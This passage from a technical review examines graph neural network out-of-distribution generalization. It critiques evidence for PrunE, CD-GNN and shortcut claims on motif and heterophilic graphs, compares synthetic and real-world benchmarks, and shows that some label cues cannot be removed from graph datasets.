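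Choosing the budget η also relies on knowledge of the generator. In the new-base split, where the base makes up about half of each graph, PrunE fails with η = 0.5 because it starts to remove motif edges, so η must be at least 0.75. On HIV scaffolds, its score hardly changes with η. This could mean the method is robust on molecules, or that it matters less there which edges the network keeps.

Two other results fit the second reading. PrunE's advantage over ERM shrinks from 22.8 points on new bases to 2.3 on new HIV scaffolds. DropEdge, which deletes random edges and can break a motif, has the worst score of 16 methods on new bases and the third-best on new HIV scaffolds.

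### Two causal subgraphs

*Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribtuion Generalization* tests what happens when the assumption of a single causal subgraph fails. In a variant of Spurious-Motif, every training, validation and test graph has two label-determining subgraphs attached to its base. These are some of the test accuracies, with standard deviations over four runs:

| Bias strength | ERM | PrunE | CIGA | AIA |
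|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.4 | 53.5 ± 3.3 | 70.4 ± 7.5 | 69.7 ± 6.8 | 71.6 ± 2.1 |
| b = 0.6 | 52.6 ± 4.6 | 74.6 ± 3.2 | 71.2 ± 2.5 | 72.0 ± 2.1 |
| b = 0.9 | 56.8 ± 8.1 | 66.8 ± 4.3 | 65.8 ± 10.4 | 58.1 ± 4.2 |

PrunE still beats ERM by 10 to 22 points when there is a second causal subgraph. But CIGA, which is designed to identify the causal part directly, does about as well within the noise. ERM also doesn't get worse as b rises, so the strength of the planted correlation doesn't seem to be the main reason it stays near 55%, and PrunE's lead may have little to do with removing a shortcut.

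The theoretical defence of this variant is unconvincing. In it, one of the causal subgraphs is C and the other is part of S. The second subgraph has just as stable a relation to the label, so calling it spurious preserves only the wording of the assumption. The argument also requires each subgraph to be sufficient by itself, which makes the variant a test of redundancy. Labels that depend on the whole graph, or on the absence of a part, would be a harder test.

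### Recurring subgraphs in heterophilic graphs

In node-level tasks, real graphs may contain structural shortcuts of their own. Linked nodes in a heterophilic graph tend to differ in class, as in fraud networks, where scammers mostly contact legitimate users. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts* that GNNs do badly on such graphs because they rely on recurring subgraphs whose labels mislead them.

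Their direct evidence comes from four generated graphs with motifs such as cycles, grids and houses. They relabelled nodes step by step so that more neighbours had different labels, and trained three GNNs at each stage. On a tree with cycles attached, a GCN's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 54.5% as the share of edges joining nodes of different classes rose from about 10% to 50%. An explainer still highlighted the cycle around a node, but the GCN now gave that node the label of most of its neighbours in the cycle.

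However, relabelling can also make the labels impossible to learn from structure, besides changing how useful the cycle is. All nodes within a subgraph have the same features, so a standard GNN can't distinguish nodes in equivalent positions. If the new labels differ between such nodes, the network can't classify them all correctly. The experiment therefore needs a control showing that the new labels were still learnable from structure. Otherwise, the drop may reflect lost information rather than a shortcut.

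The training loss points to the same conclusion. It rose at first on the relabelled graphs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the effect of a misleading shortcut. But a shortcut in the usual sense lowers the training error, which is why the network learns it.

They also derive how much class information survives a layer of averaging. Suppose there are two equally common classes with opposite average features, and every node has four neighbours. If a share h of a node's neighbours belong to its own class, one layer multiplies the average class signal by

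(1 + 4 · (2h − 1)) / 5.

For h = 0.9, the factor is 0.84. Suppose instead that half the neighbours belong to a recurring subgraph, and that 10% of these and 50% of the others share the node's class. Then h = 0.3 and the factor is −0.12, which leaves very little signal. The calculation is sound and explains why averaging over unlike neighbours weakens the signal, but it would give the same answer if those neighbours formed no recurring pattern.

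CD-GNN trains one network to learn easy patterns and another to focus on examples that are hard for the first. Wang and colleagues tested it on seven real graphs, and it had the highest accuracy on six. But the test nodes come from the same graph as the training nodes, so a shortcut that holds throughout the graph would help on both. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that CD-GNN removed a shortcut.

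The baselines were also weak. On the Roman-empire graph, CD-GNN scored 65.9% against 61.5% for GraphSAGE. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, got 80.8% from a plain GraphSAGE on the same graph and cited 85.7% for a version with extra layers. Recurring subgraphs may well act as shortcuts in real heterophilic graphs, but these experiments don't demonstrate it. Editing the subgraphs around test nodes while keeping the trained network fixed would be a more direct test.

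### Control or relevance

In *Position*, which is mainly about benchmarks, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argue that graph learning will lose relevance unless researchers test their methods on problems that people outside the field need to solve. A graph is usually an abstraction of other data and may leave out what matters. Flat molecular graphs, for example, omit the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms.

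Their experiments support the complaint. They replaced the bonds in three molecular datasets with a fixed, well-connected pattern of edges that encodes nothing about the molecule. In five of nine comparisons, networks did at least as well with these edges as with the real bonds.

One of the three datasets was MolHIV, which draws on the same collection of molecules as GOOD-HIV. With the real bonds, two networks scored 0.3 and 1.0 points higher and the third scored 0.6 points lower, all within the noise of three runs. The RINGS evaluation, with 100 runs, found an advantage for the real bonds on MolHIV, so there probably is one, but it seems small. If so, a method that finds the right subgraph has little to gain on these molecules, which may be why PrunE's large advantage on motifs nearly disappears there.

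*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) aims for practical relevance with 38 datasets from areas such as chip design, weather forecasting and social networks. One task is to use the earlier posts and interactions of users on the social network Bluesky to predict how much engagement their future posts will get. Networks that use the edges do better than an MLP. On the graph of who quoted whom, the rank correlation between predicted and actual replies is 0.18 for the MLP and 0.36 for the GNN GIN+.

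The strongest argument for testing across time is that many things change at once, as they will when someone uses the model. A designer who plants one confound cannot know whether it resembles anything a deployed network would encounter. That uncertainty may also have limited the influence of earlier generators. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report that GraphWorld was little used, partly because its tasks were synthetic.

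Generated graphs have their strongest advantage in explaining why a network fails. In the Bluesky data, the users, the content of their posts and the density of the graph all differ between training and test. The density changes because each later graph includes all the earlier interactions. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show which change caused it. Van Langendonck and colleagues also object that real benchmarks are static, so researchers can't adjust how far the test data shift, and that some kinds of graph are barely represented. They report that networks' rankings on GraphUniverse data correlate strongly with their rankings on real data.

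The two camps partly agree. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend combinatorial optimisation, such as planning routes for vehicles, partly because researchers can easily generate large datasets and test networks on larger problems. They also propose synthetic data to fill gaps in the training data for large general-purpose graph models.

GraphBench itself contains generated graphs. For its power-converter task, a program generates random valid circuits with 5, 7 or 10 components and removes duplicates, and a circuit simulator calculates each circuit's output voltage and efficiency. The task is relevant because engineers care about those values, largely regardless of where the graphs came from. A researcher could introduce a confound into these circuits, for instance by making one component more common in efficient designs, and have a test that is both relevant and controlled.

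### Cues that nobody can remove

Even in a controlled dataset, designers can break only the confounds they have thought of. Several datasets in the earlier sections had leaks that their designers probably didn't intend, such as the extra edge in the CLIP graphs and the 25 or 26 edges in BA-2Motifs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) make a stronger claim in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They trained the language model BERT on logic problems that it could in principle solve exactly. BERT was almost perfect on new problems from the same generator but failed on problems generated in a different way. They concluded that BERT had learned statistical features that inherently accompany the right answer, and that removing all of them at once is infeasible.

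The argument carries over almost exactly for some graph properties, such as connectedness. Adding an edge can never disconnect a graph, so graphs with more edges are more likely to be connected. There are 64 ways to draw edges between four numbered nodes, and the rule "connected if there are at least three edges" is right for 60 of them.

To remove this cue, a designer has to match the classes on edge count. On four nodes, only graphs with three edges occur in both classes: 16 trees, and 4 triangles with a separate node. All the disconnected graphs then have a node without neighbours and none of the connected graphs do, so the presence of such a node predicts the class perfectly. No dataset of four-node graphs can therefore remove both the edge-count cue and this one.

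Larger graphs allow closer matches:

| Nodes | Connected | Disconnected | Remaining cue for a standard GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any tree | Triangle and a separate node | A node without neighbours |
| 5 | Path | Triangle and a separate edge | Two neighbours that both have degree 1 |
| 6 | Hexagon | Two triangles | None |

On six nodes, the last cue for connectedness disappears, but the 1-WL limit then prevents a standard GNN from learning connectedness itself. Removing every cue removes everything such a network could learn from. A more expressive network could still learn the property, but matching the classes on every other statistic soon becomes impractical, because ten statistics with ten possible values each have 10 billion combinations.

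Motif datasets avoid part of this problem because the generator can draw the base independently of the motif, but part of it remains. For example, a designer could equalise the edge totals in BA-2Motifs by adding an edge to the base of every graph with a cycle motif, but then the base would predict the label.

A network won't necessarily use a cue just because the cue can't be removed from the data. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, transformers learned the exact algorithm for connectivity when the paths in the training graphs were short enough, even though node degrees still carried information about the answer. But because some cues can't be removed, researchers can't prove that a network learned a property by designing a dataset that eliminates every alternative in advance.

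Real data have the same problem, but with more cues, and the full list is unknown. A natural change, such as a new assay or a later year, can break confounds that nobody has named, but others may persist. Researchers can test for a shortcut without knowing the full list by planting a confound in real graphs. Klabunde and colleagues did this by adding class codes to the nodes of citation networks. If changing only the codes changes the predictions, the model relies on the codes, whatever other confounds the graph contains.
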